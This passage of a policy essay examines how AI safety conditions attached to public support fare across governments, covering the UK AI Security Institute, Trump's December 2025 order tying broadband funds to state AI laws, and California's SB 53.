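Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has benefited from the public machines described earlier. The Conservatives founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource. Labour kept the institute and renamed it in February 2025, placing more emphasis on security and crime and none on bias. Its priority access will matter more as demand approaches the machines' capacity, giving other researchers a reason to object.

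In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers include other governments, charities and companies, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits. Sharing the cost makes the fund less dependent on any one government. It also means that AI companies help pay for research on the risks of their own products, which would matter more if governments paid a smaller share.

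In the United States, the goals of the National AI Research Resource include AI interpretability, security and trust. Being listed as goals doesn't reserve any computing time for these fields, so their researchers compete with everyone else for it.

Biden's order on federal land would not have filled this gap. It called for companies to plan how they would offer spare computing to start-ups and small firms on fair terms, and did not mention safety researchers. The Oak Ridge solicitation lets bidders offer computing to researchers connected with the Energy Department as part of their payment for the land.

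### A condition aimed at state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump used a funding condition for the opposite purpose, to discourage states from regulating AI. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous. The department was then to make states with those laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for part of the money in a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband internet. The order also asked other agencies to determine whether they could give grants only to states that either did not pass such laws or agreed not to enforce them.

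The condition covers the roughly $20 billion left over after states have paid for building networks. The sum is that large because the administration changed the program's rules in 2025 to favor cheaper technology. The laws that could disqualify a state include those that make developers disclose information in ways the administration considers unconstitutional. SB 53 requires developers to disclose safety reports, so California could lose broadband money.

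The order did not cut off any money, but it can still influence a state legislature that has yet to vote on an AI bill. If a state expects $500 million of leftover broadband money and thinks passing the bill creates a 20% chance of losing it, the bill has an expected cost of $100 million. Rural legislators who want the broadband money may oppose the bill for that reason alone. The state might win the money back in court, but only years after the vote.

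A state that challenges the condition has good arguments. Congress did not mention AI laws when it wrote the rules of the broadband program. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on federal money for states must be unambiguous and should relate to the purpose of the program. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. Judge Talwani's July 2026 ruling against grant terminations also relied partly on the rule that the government must state its conditions clearly.

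The government's best reply is that Congress gave Commerce some discretion over how states use the leftover money not needed to build the networks. The order also applies only as far as federal law allows, which makes it hard to challenge before a court can see how Commerce has applied it. If these arguments let a president deny broadband money to states that regulate AI, a future administration could use them to require regulation instead.

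### Legal form or political interest

The conditions in this section and in the chip program took four legal forms. The table compares them by form and by whether the second Trump administration wanted what they required.

| Condition | Legal form | Did the administration want it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip production in countries such as China | Statute | Yes | Kept |
| Congress's rules for the national chip research center | Statute | Little sign of it | Still law, but partly neglected |
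| Childcare and profit-sharing terms in chip awards | Signed contract | No | Removed from some awards |
| Checks on foreign investors at federal sites | Executive order | Yes | Revoked, then restored in stricter form |
| Security standards at federal sites | Executive order | Yes | Revoked, then replaced by negotiated plans |
| Agreement to cooperate on model evaluations at federal sites | Executive order | Not as a requirement | Revoked and apparently not replaced |
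| Hourly matching with new clean power | Executive order | No | Revoked and not replaced |
| Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Voluntary agreement | Yes | Continued |
| Protection of households from data centers' power costs | Executive order, then a voluntary pledge | Yes | Continues as a pledge |

Whether the administration wanted a condition predicts its outcome better than the condition's legal form does. All five conditions that the administration wanted survived or returned. Order 14141 is the clearest comparison because its duties had the same legal form and lapsed on the same day. The Energy Department restored the duties on foreign influence and site security but not the clean power rule.

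Most surprisingly, the voluntary agreements survived the change of government. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. Either company could have withdrawn, but the work continued after Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Although the agreements were the weakest legal form, they outlasted an executive order that would have required similar cooperation at federal sites. Both sides benefited, since the government learned what the models could do and the companies got expert testing. A company that expected a bad result might be less willing to continue.

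A condition's legal form matters most when the government does not want the condition. Commerce neglected some of Congress's rules for the chip research center but could not repeal them, while Trump could end the clean power rule with a signature.

A signed contract protects safety conditions less well than terms that benefit the recipient, who will object if the government breaks those terms. Safety conditions burden the recipient, so a company is usually glad when a new government offers to drop them. Commerce removed the childcare terms by amending awards, and the companies had no reason to resist. The people whom safety conditions protect haven't signed the contract and usually can't enforce it. The theory that beneficiaries defend programs predicts that such conditions will be easy to remove, because their beneficiaries are the general public.

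This comparison has two weaknesses. First, an administration's interests are hard to measure except by its actions, so interest will tend to look like a good predictor. The fact sheet about climate requirements and the congressman's lobbying for Paducah are independent evidence of interest, but there is little such evidence for the evaluation duty. Second, the sample is small. Only three of the nine conditions concern the security or testing of AI models, and one of those was a voluntary agreement with no subsidy. None has yet gone through the full sequence, in which a company accepts a safety duty in return for public support, a hostile government takes over, and someone tries to enforce the duty.

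### Conditions on support, or a separate law

The main argument for attaching safety duties to public support is that it is faster than passing a law. Biden's order took one signature, while California needed two attempts over two years to pass a transparency law. A company that accepts the support also agrees to the duties, which leaves it less room to challenge them in court. As landlord, the government can also check things that a general law may not reach. The Oak Ridge terms let officials enter the property at reasonable times, which would help them see whether a company protects its model weights.

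The argument is weaker when the support is worth little to the company. Suppose a company could open a data center a year sooner on a federal site than on the best private one, and the year is worth $500 million to it. The company would accept safety conditions that cost $50 million. If the government then speeds up permits on private land too, cutting the federal site's advantage to $20 million, the company will build elsewhere and avoid the conditions. Trump took a step in this direction in July 2025, when he ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits on both federal and private land. At Paducah, the government is providing the land while private investors pay more than $100 billion, so the company could probably find another site if the conditions were costly.

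SB 53, a separate California law, covers large developers that do business in the state whether or not they take public support, and it stays in force when a subsidy ends. It applies even if such a developer trains its models on private land in Texas.

Enforcement is a problem for both approaches. The Energy Department's strongest penalty is to end a lease, which would shut a site that employs hundreds of people and supplies power to the region. Officials would be reluctant to do that for anything short of a disaster, and companies know it. SB 53's fines, by contrast, are small. They are capped at $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine would cost such a developer less than 0.2% of that revenue.

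A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override it with a federal law. Companies that dislike having different rules in different states have a strong reason to lobby for such a law. They had no similar need to lobby against the evaluation duty in Biden's order, because any company that disliked it could build elsewhere.
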